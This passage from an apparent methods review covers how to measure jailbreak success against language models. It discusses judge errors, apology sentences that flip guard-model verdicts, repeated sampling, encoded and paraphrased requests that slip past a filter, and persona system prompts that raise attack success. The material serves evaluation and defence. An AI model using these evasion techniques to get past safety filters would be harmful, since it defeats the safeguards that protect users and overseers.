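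The second dataset contains no refusals, only responses that engage with the request, and 73 of its 330 responses are successful jailbreaks. A judge that labelled every response a failed jailbreak would agree with people 78% of the time. The judge from JailbreakBench agreed with people 85.5% of the time, but about a third of the responses it flagged as successful jailbreaks were not.

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested judges on 596 human-labelled responses from HarmBench. The HarmBench classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful responses, and 83.5% of the responses it flagged were harmful. Three small general-purpose models given a short rubric caught 65%, 17% and 6% of the harmful responses. Gao didn't tune the rubric, and larger models would probably do better. An evaluator who used one of the two weaker models without checking it would report that a model was very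 safe even if it wasn't.

Schwinn and colleagues report a much worse result. On 2,746 responses, half of which people had labelled harmful, four established judges did only slightly better than chance on average. But another automatic judge had already flagged every one of these responses, so the harmless half consisted entirely of that judge's false positives. That probably explains much of the gap between their result and Mu's. Their figure is a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary traffic, where plain refusals are common and easy to recognise. It is more relevant to an evaluator who hopes to use a second judge to filter out the first one's false positives.

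### Apologies that hide harmful answers

Guard models, classifiers of the kind that services use as filters, can also mistake an apology followed by a harmful answer for a refusal, as phrase matching does. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested nine guard models on responses that humans had labeled harmful, adding one sentence of refusal to each and leaving the harmful text unchanged.

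WildGuard-7B did worst when the refusal sentence came at the start of the response. At least one of three refusal sentences changed its verdict from harmful to unharmful on 37.7% of the harmful responses, while at least one of three control sentences without a refusal did so on only 0.7%. Without an added sentence, WildGuard had correctly flagged 67.4% of the harmful responses, so the refusal sentences reversed more than half of those verdicts.

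Feng and colleagues traced this to the training data. WildGuard's training set has 21,286 responses to harmful prompts, half of which are refusals, all labelled unharmful. A classifier never trained on a refusal followed by harmful text can learn to treat an apology as proof of safety. Two guards trained on data with more varied safe responses changed their verdicts on only about 5% of responses, close to their rate for the control sentences. Those guards differ from WildGuard in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove the cause. An experiment that altered the guards directly gives some further support. When Feng and colleagues suppressed a small set of internal components in seven guards, their average rate of changed verdicts fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, and they still recognised genuine refusals about as well as before.

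Rubric judges have the same problem. In Gao's test, adding a refusal sentence before the harmful text reversed between 39% and 88% of the correct flags from the three general models. It reversed only 0.4% of the HarmBench classifier's correct flags, but an automated search that used the classifier's own weights found strings that fooled it in 21 of 30 cases. Two people read 80 of the responses whose flags had been reversed, and all 80 were still harmful. In two cases, the refusal sentence had also misled one of the readers.

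All these errors make a model look safer than it is. They also affect some attacks more than others, since an attack that tends to produce an apology followed by compliance will look weaker than one that produces plain compliance.

### Service errors recorded as refusals

A test program can also record a refusal when the model has written nothing. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026), four models each attacked a deliberately vulnerable server in 100 runs. The prompt described the work as an authorised security test. An early draft of the paper reported that Claude Sonnet 4 refused in 42% of its runs.

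Erdem went back to the full logs and found that the refusals were server failures. Anthropic's service had been overloaded during part of the test, and 91 of Claude's 1,135 calls had returned an error. The control program gave these errors the same label as refusals, and 42 of the 100 runs contained at least one. All 91 entries held the same error message and arrived after about half a second, while real answers took at least two seconds. In one run, Claude had carried out four steps of the attack under the same instructions before the error appeared.

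Erdem withdrew the 42% figure. Across all 400 runs, no model kept refusing after the program reminded it once that the test was authorised. The errors also distorted the attack results, because they cut short 39 of Claude's 100 runs and left it with 61 complete successes. Relabelling the errors corrects the refusal rate, but measuring how often Claude would have succeeded without them would require new runs.

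Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describe a more general version of this mistake. Many testing tools record any response they can't score as a failed attack, including failed calls, truncated answers and blocks by the provider. Unlike server overload, some of these events depend on the content of the request. A provider's filter is more likely to cut off an answer that was becoming harmful. If a judge catches 90% of the successful attacks it scores, but 30% of successful attacks go unscored, the test catches only 63% of them. Noumi and colleagues recommend a third category for responses that can't be scored, with its size reported next to the other two. Even a test that counts a filter's blocks as refusals should not count server overload as one.

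### Partly helpful answers

Newer training methods make a yes-or-no label harder to apply, even when the judge makes no mistake. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* compares two wordings of the same technical question about igniting fireworks material from a distance. The older model o3, which was trained to refuse, fully answered the neutral wording but flatly declined the more suspicious one, so its refusal depended on the user's apparent intent rather than the danger of the answer.

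OpenAI instead trained GPT-5 to choose among a direct answer, a refusal that offers alternatives, and a "safe completion", which gives general guidance and leaves out the details that would make it dangerous. For each response, one score *s* between 0 and 1 measures safety, with middling values for minor violations, and another score *h* measures helpfulness. The reward is their product:

$$r = h \times s$$

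A response with a severe violation gets no reward, however helpful it is. A safe response can get a high reward by either answering or declining in a useful way, so the reward does not favor a clear refusal over a partial answer.

GPT-5's response to the fireworks question opens with an apology, withholds the figures, points to safety standards and offers to draft a checklist. Phrase matching would count this as a refusal. If GPT-5 had given the same general advice without the apology, phrase matching would count it as a successful jailbreak, even though the attacker would have gained nothing more. Careful human labelers face a similar difficulty. On the scale that Schwinn and colleagues used, the line between harmless and harmful falls between levels 2 and 3. A response with "incomplete information" is an indirect refusal at level 2, and one with incomplete instructions is partial compliance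 at level 3.

OpenAI's own evaluation labels each response safe or unsafe instead of judging whether it is a refusal, then rates the helpfulness of the safe responses on a four-point scale. In a controlled experiment that changed only the safety training, the new training method made responses to ambiguous requests safer and kept safety on clearly malicious requests about the same. A refusal rate would not show that improvement, and could even fall because of it.

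### When unsafe answers are rare

Judging errors matter most when nearly all responses are safe. Suppose a model gives 10,000 responses to harmful requests, 50 (0.5%) of which are truly unsafe, and a judge flags 90% of the unsafe responses (its sensitivity) and 2% of the safe ones (its false positive rate).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Not unsafe | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
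| Total | 244 | 9,756 | 10,000 |

The judge labels 98% of the responses correctly. But it flags 2.44% of them, nearly five times the true rate, and only 45 of its 244 flags (about 18%) are right.

This judge isn't unusually bad. JADES, the best in Mu's comparison, had false positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%, though on harder material than plain refusals. Gao's figures for the HarmBench classifier imply a false positive rate of about 16%. Most of the classifier's flags were right in Gao's test because about 45% of the responses were harmful. If only 0.5% were harmful and its error rates stayed the same, only about 3% of its flags would be right. The share of correct flags in a validation set therefore doesn't apply to a test where unsafe answers are much rarer.

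Schwinn and colleagues found something close to the worked example in real data. Of 6,642 responses that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful, people rated 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless, so about 22% of the flags were right. (The paper swaps the two percentages.) Noumi and colleagues' own testing tool also reported many jailbreaks that were mostly refusals quoting the harmful phrase. They suggest passing flagged responses to a second judge. This helps only if the two judges make different mistakes, so using the same model with two different prompts would add little.

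If an evaluator knows the judge's error rates, a simple formula removes their effect. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, take it from work on imperfect tests by Rogan and Gladen in 1978. Let *p̂* be the flagged share, TPR the sensitivity and FPR the false positive rate. The estimated true rate is

$$\hat\alpha = \frac{\hat p - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}} = \frac{0.0244 - 0.02}{0.90 - 0.02} = 0.005$$

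The subtraction removes the flags the judge would produce even if every response were safe. The division then corrects for the unsafe responses the judge misses. Together they recover the 0.5% exactly.

In practice, evaluators have to estimate the error rates from a sample that people have labelled, and the result depends heavily on the false positive rate. If that rate were 1.5%, the same 244 flags would imply a true rate of 1.06%. At 2.4% they would imply 0.05%, and at 2.5% the formula gives a negative number. Sensitivity has much less effect here. Lowering it from 90% to 70% moves the estimate only from 0.5% to 0.65%.

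Lee and colleagues give a formula for the variance that shows where the uncertainty comes from. With *n* test responses, and a separate human-labelled sample of *m*<sub>0</sub> safe and *m*<sub>1</sub> unsafe responses, it is

$$\text{Var}(\hat\alpha) \approx \frac{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + (1-\hat\alpha)^2\,\dfrac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{m_0} + \hat\alpha^2\,\dfrac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{m_1}}{(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})^2}$$

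With 500 safe and 100 unsafe responses in the labelled sample, the standard error is 0.73 percentage points, which is larger than the 0.5% the evaluator wants to measure. About 94% of the variance comes from the middle term, the uncertainty about false positives, so collecting more responses from the model barely helps. With the example's 10,000 responses, people would have to label about 28,000 safe responses to bring the standard error down to 0.2 points.

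Weak judges also make the estimate less precise, because its denominator, TPR − FPR, is small. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, calls this difference *J*, and the variance of the estimate grows as 1/*J*². In this example *J* is 0.88. If it were 0.3 and nothing else changed, the variance would be almost nine times as large.

Fiedler also shows that reusing a judge's error rates from one model to correct another's scores can mislead. In a test on biology questions, the judges graded one model's answers much more accurately than the other's. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put the wrong model ahead, with an interval that made the result look certain. Lee and colleagues had shown that the formula works on new data as long as the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is truly right or wrong. That assumption is doubtful for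 jailbreak responses, because an opening apology can greatly change a judge's verdicts.

### Validating a reported rate

When there are few flags, people should read all of them. In the worked example, one annotator spending two minutes on each of the 244 flagged responses would need about eight hours. That would cost around $220 at $27.50 an hour, the rate paid in one study in Ran and colleagues' review. Reading the flags also removes the need for the false positive rate, the most fragile part of the calculation. If people confirm 45 unsafe responses, the evaluator only has to allow for missed cases. A sensitivity of 90% gives a total of 50, and sensitivities between 80% and 95% give totals between 47 and 56.

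At least two readers should label each response independently, without knowing which model or attack produced it. For chemistry or biology, some readers need enough expertise to tell a working answer from a confident but useless one. If there are too many flagged responses to read, the next best choice is a random sample from each combination of model and attack.

Finding the unsafe responses that the judge missed is harder. In the example, only 5 of the 9,756 unflagged responses are unsafe, so a random sample of 500 would contain none of them about three times in four. Evaluators can measure sensitivity better on a collection of known unsafe responses to the same kinds of attack. If the judge under test helped to select that collection, the responses it missed will be absent. Schwinn and colleagues used a judge to select responses for labeling, so evaluators can't use those labels to measure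 how much that judge missed.

A judge also has to be tested on the same unit that the reported rate counts, whether that is a single response or a request with many responses. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a false positive rate of only 1% would, if its errors were independent, wrongly count about 39.5% of requests as broken when each request gets 50 responses. A judge that does well on single responses may therefore be useless for a rate that counts a request as broken if any one of its responses is unsafe.

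After these checks, an evaluator can publish the numbers of responses, flags, confirmed cases and unscored cases, along with the judge's version and its rule for what counts as a successful attack. In the example, the evaluator would report 45 confirmed unsafe responses in 10,000 as the observed result, and 0.5% as an estimate that depends on the judge's sensitivity.

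## What happens when the same request is asked many times

A model can refuse a request once and answer it the next time, because the software that runs it usually picks each token at random, according to probabilities that the model computes. If a model refuses a certain request 98% of the time, an evaluator who asks once will almost certainly record a refusal, but someone who asks 100 times will probably get at least one answer.

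A setting called temperature controls how much the choice varies. If the model gives token *i* the score *z<sub>i</sub>*, then at temperature *T* the token's probability is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose a response has only two possible openings, and the refusal scores 4 points higher than the compliant one. The model picks the compliant opening 1.8% of the time at temperature 1, 0.03% at temperature 0.5 and 12% at temperature 2. At temperature 0, the software always picks the highest-scoring token, which here is the refusal.

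A model can give different responses to the same prompt even at temperature 0. For *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Claude models at that setting. Repeated responses matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Haiku 4.5, but only 58.5% of the time for Sonnet 4.6.

### How often refusals change

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests without a jailbreak to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model responded to every request 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. A judge labelled each response as refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests got more than one label across its 20 responses. The five responses at temperature 0 got more than one label for 7.8% of requests, compared with 19.4% at temperature 1.

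Some of these changes came from the judge, which occasionally gave different labels to identical responses. Others were only between refusal and partial help. When Larsen counted partial help as refusal, the share of requests whose labels changed fell from 24.9% to 11.4%.

Larsen recommends at least three responses per request because the majority label of three matches the majority label of all 20 about 95% of the time. This standard is reasonable for finding a model's usual behaviour but poor for finding rare failures. If a model complies with a request once in 20 tries, the majority label is still "refusal", and a three-response test that misses the unsafe response counts as correct.

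### One hundred responses to each request

Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2-7B and collected 100 responses to each at temperature 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models locally. With one response per request, none of their three judges had found a success. With 100, phrase matching counted all 50 requests as successful, the trained classifier 80% and the rubric judge 50%. One of the researchers, reading informally, put the figure at about 42%.

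Some responses that phrase matching counted as successes were incoherent text containing words from the request. The rubric judge and the manual reading agreed on most cases, so the more believable result is between two fifths and half of the requests.

The experiment is good evidence that a model can refuse every request in a test and still answer many of them when asked again. It can't show how often a current commercial model would do so, because Llama 2-7B is a small model from 2023, and newer models have different safety training and often have filters around them. Small models may also produce more garbled text, which a lenient judge can mistake for a successful attack. Nguyen and colleagues ran the whole experiment only once, so nobody knows how much the 50% would vary between runs.

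Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, they sent it 100 different harmful requests, 100 times each at temperature 1. The model gave at least one unsafe answer to 52 of them, again without a jailbreak. They judged the answers with GPT-5 mini, which they had checked against human labels. Chouldechova and colleagues found an 83% success rate within 50 tries on Llama 2-7B, but they used temperature 2 and the set of 160 prompts, many of which they considered not clearly harmful.

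### The chance of at least one success

Suppose each response to a request has the same probability *p* of being unsafe, and the responses are independent. The probability that one response is safe is 1 − *p*, so the probability that all *K* are safe is (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>. The probability of at least one unsafe response is

$$P(\text{success within } K) = 1-(1-p)^K$$

With *p* = 1%, this is about 10% after 10 tries, 50% after 69 and 63% after 100.

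The formula helps explain how Llama 2-7B could pass a test with one response per request. If all 50 requests had the same *p*, a 50% success rate within 100 tries would mean *p* was about 0.7%. A test with one response per request would then produce no unsafe responses about 71% of the time.

But requests rarely have the same *p*, and putting an average rate into the formula can give a badly wrong answer. If request *i* has probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, the expected share of *n* requests broken within *K* tries is

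$$S(K) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^K\right]$$

The table shows this share for four sets of requests. In each set, an average of 1% of responses are unsafe.

| How the 1% is spread | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every request has a 1% chance | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| Chances vary smoothly, most of them tiny | 1% | 8.0% | 31% | 55% |
| One request in 10 has a 10% chance, the rest none | 1% | 6.5% | 10% | 10% |
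| One request in 100 always gets an unsafe answer, the rest never | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The first row always has the highest share of broken requests. Once a request has produced one unsafe answer, further unsafe answers to it don't raise that share, so the share is lower when unsafe answers are concentrated in a few requests. Applying the simple formula to an average rate therefore gives an upper limit on the share.

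### Telling the cases apart

An overall unsafe rate of 1% can mean that every request has a 1% chance of getting an unsafe response, or that one request in 100 always gets one and the rest never do. An evaluator can distinguish these cases by counting the unsafe responses to each request separately. With 100 responses to each of 100 requests, the first case would give about 37 requests with no unsafe responses, 37 with one, and 26 with two or more. In the second case, all 100 unsafe responses would belong to one request.

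Zhang and colleagues' results show how large the difference can be. The table gives three of their tests on the model Gemma-2-9B, each with 100 requests and 100 responses per request. The third column gives the result of applying the simple formula to the average rate. SAGE is a defence that instructs the model to assess a request before answering it, and the filter is the classifier LlamaGuard-3-8B.

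| Test | Unsafe responses | Formula's prediction | Requests actually broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, random spelling changes | 4.28% | 98.7% | 62% |
| Filter, encoded request | 4.44% | 98.9% | 10% |
| SAGE, encoded request | 0.23% | 20.6% | 12% |

The first two tests had almost the same average rate of unsafe responses, but in one of them six times as many requests got at least one unsafe response. With the filter, 444 unsafe responses came from 10 requests, or about 44 each. With SAGE, 23 came from 12 requests. A single response was about 19 times as likely to be unsafe with the filter as with SAGE, but the two are too close to rank against someone who asks 100 times.

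The same counts give the whole curve up to the number of responses collected. If *k<sub>i</sub>* of the *M* responses to request *i* are unsafe, Zhang and colleagues calculate the success rate within *N* tries as

$$\text{ASR}(N) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-\binom{M-k_i}{N}\Big/\binom{M}{N}\right]$$

The fraction is the probability that *N* responses picked at random from the *M* are all safe. If a request has two unsafe responses out of 100, ten picked at random will include at least one of them 19% of the time. The calculation needs no assumption about how *p* varies between requests.

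### Predicting results for more tries

To predict the results of 1,000 tries from 100, an evaluator has to assume something about the requests that haven't yet produced an unsafe response. The obvious method takes each request's observed rate of unsafe responses as its true *p*. This assumes that a request with no unsafe responses in 100 tries will never produce one, so the method underestimates how many requests will produce one in 1,000 tries.

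Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, instead assume that the probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. (The second row of the earlier table uses one.) Its parameter *α* describes how many requests have very small probabilities, and a lower *α* means more of them. For large numbers of tries, the share of unbroken requests shrinks in proportion to *N*<sup>−*α*</sup>, so a result after *n* tries gives a prediction for *N*:

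$$\text{ASR}(N) \approx 1-\big(1-\text{ASR}(n)\big)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

If 60% of requests have broken after 100 tries and *α* is 0.4, for example, the formula predicts 84% after 1,000.

An attack's success rate at 1,000 tries can be estimated from 100 tries. In tests of three attacks on Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini, using 159 requests and two judges, these estimates missed the true rate by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. One attack was less successful than another on the first try but overtook it by the 15th, so a ranking based on single tries can be wrong when an attacker keeps trying.

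For any one request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that the average of this chance over many requests can still follow a much slower power law, if enough of them have tiny success probabilities. The decline slows because the easy requests succeed early, leaving mostly hard ones.

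A beta distribution also assumes that every request has some chance of succeeding, so the predicted success rate always approaches 100% as the number of tries grows. If some requests actually have no chance under a given attack, the true rate will level off below 100% and the prediction will be too high. This error could appear at a million tries even if the prediction fits well at 1,000.

### What changes between tries

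Repeating a request helps an attacker only if something differs between tries, which can be the model's sampling or the wording of the request. Zhang and colleagues separated these two effects on Llama-3.1-8B. When they sent one fixed encoded version of each request 100 times, 13 of 100 requests got past the LlamaGuard filter, compared with 57 when they encoded a different paraphrase each time. The filter classifies the same text the same way every time, so a fixed prompt has only one chance to pass it.

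SAGE has the opposite weakness. The model produces its safety assessment and its answer in one response, so each new try samples the safety decision again. The fixed encoded prompt succeeded on 67 requests, and changing the wording made no clear difference. In separate tests, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the number of successful attacks from 59 to 16. Without a defence, the same change cut it only from 96 to 83. Zhang and colleagues recommend making the safety decision in a separate call with no randomness, but they didn't measure how many harmless requests this would block.

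An attacker can also vary the settings of an attack. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, the best of 36 versions of an encoding attack succeeded on 17 of 100 requests to Llama-3.1-8B, while trying all 36 versions succeeded on 43.

### Temperature and system prompts

A higher temperature can make repeated tries more effective without changing the success rate of a single try much. Chouldechova and colleagues collected 49 responses to each of 100 prompts under each of 49 sampling settings on Llama 2 models. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the rate of at least one success in 49 tries rose clearly with temperature.

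A higher temperature spreads the risk over more prompts. Many prompts that had usually succeeded did so less often, while others went from almost no chance of success to a small one. Over 49 tries, a prompt whose success rate falls from 100% to 90% will still almost certainly succeed at least once, but one whose rate rises from 0 to 2% goes from no chance of succeeding to a 63% chance.

The system prompt can matter as much as sampling. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, tested seven open models with three attacks and 50 requests. They set the temperature to 0, kept the text of each jailbreak fixed, and compared the default condition with five system prompts that each gave the model a personality, such as conscientious or extraverted.

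One attack's success rate on Llama 2-7B rose from 2% to 58% under one of the personalities. Another attack's rate on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 54% to 2%. Ordinary job-like roles had large effects too. Across 15 of them, the rate on Llama 2-13B ranged from 4% for a performance engineer to 64% for a philosophy tutor, compared with 14% by default. Requests without a jailbreak never succeeded under the default or any of the five personalities.

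In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality gave a higher rate than the default. That count somewhat overstates the effect, because the highest of five rates will often be slightly above a single rate, and some of the increases amounted to one request. The largest increase also depended on the requests used, since the same attack never succeeded against Llama 2-7B on two other test sets under any of the six conditions. Still, changes of 50 percentage points are too large to ignore, and an evaluator who repeated each request 100 times under only the default system prompt would miss them.

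### Jailbreaks that work only sometimes

An attacker who needs only one answer can use an unreliable jailbreak and repeat the request until it works. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) treats the number of responses as part of the attack, so an attacker can divide a fixed budget between improving the prompt and asking again. A prompt that works every time is much harder to find. If a jailbreak succeeds on 80% of independent tries, at least one of ten tries will almost certainly succeed, but all ten will succeed only 11% of the time.

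To measure this kind of consistency, Monteuuis and colleagues ran four attacks on five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using two versions of the classifier Llama Guard as judges. When they required ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one, attack success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points. PAIR's success rate, for example, fell from 96% to 80%.

The drop in success rates disappeared when Monteuuis and colleagues set the judge's temperature to 0, so it came from the judge changing its verdicts rather than from unreliable jailbreaks. Under the ten-verdict rule, one multi-turn attack succeeded 32% of the time at a judge temperature of 1 and 86% at 0. Changing the target model's temperature moved success rates by at most 18 points, in no consistent direction. Some of these comparisons used only ten requests, so one request could move a rate by 10 points. The judge's effect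 is much larger than that, and evaluators can remove it by setting the judge's temperature to 0.

### Reporting repeated tries

A report should give the number of responses allowed per request, because it can change which attack ranks higher. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on the model Vicuna. A nested-fiction attack had a success rate of 32% with one response per request, and a rewriting attack had a rate of 64% with up to 25. When both were allowed at most five responses per request, the nested-fiction attack's rate was 66% and the rewriting attack's was 16%. The rewriting attack also had one search instead of five separate ones in the second comparison, so the number of responses doesn't explain the whole reversal.

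Evaluators should try the plain request, without the jailbreak, as many times as they try the attack. Otherwise, they can't tell how much of the success came from the jailbreak rather than from asking again. They should also report the temperature and other sampling settings for both the target model and the judge, along with the system prompt.

Many attacks stop at the first response that a judge flags as unsafe, which can distort the measured share of unsafe responses. Suppose one request always gets an unsafe answer, another never does, and each can be tried up to ten times. An attack that stops at the first success collects one unsafe response and ten safe ones, an unsafe share of 9%, although the average probability of an unsafe answer is 50%. If the flag was a mistake, stopping also prevents later tries that might have succeeded. Collecting the same number of responses to every request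 gives a better measurement.

Evaluators should also check that the tries differ. Zhang and colleagues found that one of their early tests had sent a fixed prompt at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed, so its 100 responses were nearly identical. They now count the distinct responses to each request, though a low count can be legitimate when a filter returns the same refusal every time.

An evaluator who knows how many responses to each request were unsafe can publish the cumulative success rate after 1, 10 and 100 tries, or the full curve. If the curve is still rising at the last try, a more persistent attacker would probably get unsafe responses to more requests. If it has levelled off, the remaining requests are either much harder or impossible for that attack to succeed on under those settings.

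## What zero or a few unsafe outputs can prove

A model that gives no unsafe answers in a test may still have a true failure rate above zero. A model that fails on 5% of requests, for example, will give no unsafe answers in about 8% of 50-request tests. An evaluator can calculate which failure rates such a result makes unlikely.

### The rule of three

If *n* independent requests each have the same probability *p* of an unsafe answer, the probability that all *n* answers are safe is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, as with repeated tries. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that would still produce a clean test one time in 20:

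$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, and ln 0.05 is about −3. Hanley and Lippman-Hand described this "rule of three" in a medical journal in 1983. Kaur (2026) applies it to AI safety tests in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*.

| Requests, none with an unsafe answer | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | About one in |
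|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 17 |
| 520 (the size of AdvBench) | 0.57% | 174 |
| 2,100 (the largest test set Kaur examined) | 0.14% | 701 |

Halving the bound takes twice as many requests. The 0.57% bound is on the rate of answers the judge flags as unsafe. If the judge catches only 90% of unsafe answers, the bound on the rate of all unsafe answers rises to 0.64%.

A test with no unsafe answers is evidence only about the kind of request it used. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) sent 100 single-message jailbreaks to each of six open models, and four gave no unsafe answers. For each of those four, the upper bound on the rate of unsafe answers to such attacks is 3%. Attacks spread over four messages got unsafe answers from the same models in 5% to 76% of conversations, even though a monitoring program checked every turn.

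### Intervals for a few failures

If a test finds some unsafe answers, the evaluator can report a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that should include the true rate in 95% of repeated tests. The textbook method uses a normal distribution centred on the observed rate *p̂*:

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

This formula works badly when the observed failure rate is near zero. With no failures, the square root is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, which wrongly implies certainty that the model never fails. With one, two or three failures in a test of at least 14 requests, the lower end is negative, which is impossible for a failure rate.

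A 95% interval based on the central limit theorem (CLT) often misses the true rate when failures are rare. If the true rate is 1%, a test of 100 requests has a 37% chance of finding no failures, and the interval then excludes the true rate. The interval therefore contains the true rate only about 63% of the time. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found a milder problem when they simulated tests with true rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 100 items, the 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time.

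The Clopper-Pearson interval avoids the normal approximation. For *k* failures, its upper limit *p<sub>U</sub>* is the rate at which *k* or fewer failures would have a probability of only 2.5%:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,p_U^{\,i}\,(1-p_U)^{n-i}=0.025$$

The lower limit is the failure rate at which *k* or more failures would have a 2.5% probability. The rule of three approximates the upper limit when *k* = 0, with the whole 5% placed on that side.

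The Wilson interval keeps the normal approximation but calculates the standard error from each candidate rate *p* instead of the observed one, so the error doesn't vanish when *p̂* is zero. The interval includes every *p* for which

$$|\hat p-p|\;\le\;1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

| Failures in 100 requests | Normal approximation | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% | 0% to 3.6% |
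| 1 | −1.0% to 3.0% | 0.18% to 5.4% | 0.03% to 5.4% |
| 3 | −0.3% to 6.3% | 1.0% to 8.5% | 0.6% to 8.5% |

The Clopper-Pearson interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. It is usually wider than necessary, so Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson intervals or a Bayesian alternative. But Wilson intervals can be too narrow when failures are very rare. If the true rate is 0.15%, a test of 100 requests finds at least one failure 14% of the time, and the Wilson interval then lies entirely above the true rate.

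Some of the lowest published rates are based on very few unsafe answers. Li and colleagues, for example, found one unsafe answer in 520 when they tested GPT-5.2 on AdvBench, a rate of 0.19%. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 0.005% to 1.07%, so the true rate could be more than five times the reported one.

When a test uses very few requests, the success rate of the same attack can also vary widely between runs. Monteuuis and colleagues ran attacks with five different random seeds, and in one set-up with ten requests the success rate varied by 50 percentage points. If each request had a 50% chance of success, the highest and lowest of five runs would differ by about 37 points on average through chance alone.

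### How much a clean result should change someone's mind

Kaur's paper goes beyond upper bounds and asks how strongly a clean result favours one failure rate over another. It compares a higher rate *p* with a lower rate *rp*, usually with *r* = 0.5, so that the lower rate is half the higher one. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean test at the higher rate divided by its probability at the lower rate:

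$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p}{1-rp}\right)^n$$

The new odds of the higher rate are the earlier odds multiplied by Λ<sub>0</sub>. If Λ<sub>0</sub> is near 1, the result provides almost no evidence for either rate.

A model with a 1% failure rate has a 0.5% chance of producing no unsafe outputs in a test of 520 requests, and a model with a 0.5% rate has a 7.4% chance. Someone who considered the two rates equally likely before the test should, after a clean result, give the higher one a probability of about 7%. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the chances of a clean result are 59% and 77%, and the same person should lower the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to 44%.

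If *τ* is the largest likelihood ratio that the evaluator will accept, the required number of requests is

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\ln \tau}{\ln\left[(1-p)/(1-rp)\right]}\;\approx\;\frac{-\ln\tau}{p(1-r)}$$

The right value of *τ* depends on how harmful it is to release an unsafe model compared with delaying a safe one. Kaur calculates these sample sizes for *r* = 0.5.

| What a clean test should achieve | Rate of 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
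|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the higher rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Have less than a 5% chance of occurring at the higher rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Existing benchmarks are large enough to test for common harms but far too small for rare ones. At a failure rate of 1 in 100, seven of the eight test sets that Kaur examined have at least the 299 items needed for the 5% standard, and AdvBench's 520 items are enough for a tenfold change in the odds. At 1 in 1,000, none of the eight has the 2,995 items needed for that standard, and a model with that rate would pass AdvBench without a failure 59% of the time. At 1 in 100,000, a tenfold change in the odds would take more than 200 times as many requests as the largest set has.

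The formula can also be turned around to find the lowest rate that a benchmark can certify. If *N* is the largest number of requests an evaluator can afford, that rate is

$$p_{\min}\approx\frac{-\ln\tau}{N(1-r)}$$

A test of 100,000 requests with no unsafe outputs can halve the odds of any failure rate above about 1 in 72,000, and can cut the odds tenfold for any rate above about 1 in 22,000. Kaur argues that for rarer failures, developers should look for other evidence instead of asking for bigger benchmarks of the same kind. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular harm is that rare, since the rates for subjects such as biological weapons are largely unmeasured.

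A benchmark large enough to certify one model may be too small to compare two. An evaluator needs about 3,679 requests per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a model that fails on 1% of requests and one that fails on 0.5%. With AdvBench, the chance is 22.6%.

### When one failure outweighs a clean test

The likelihood ratio for exactly one unsafe answer in *n* requests is

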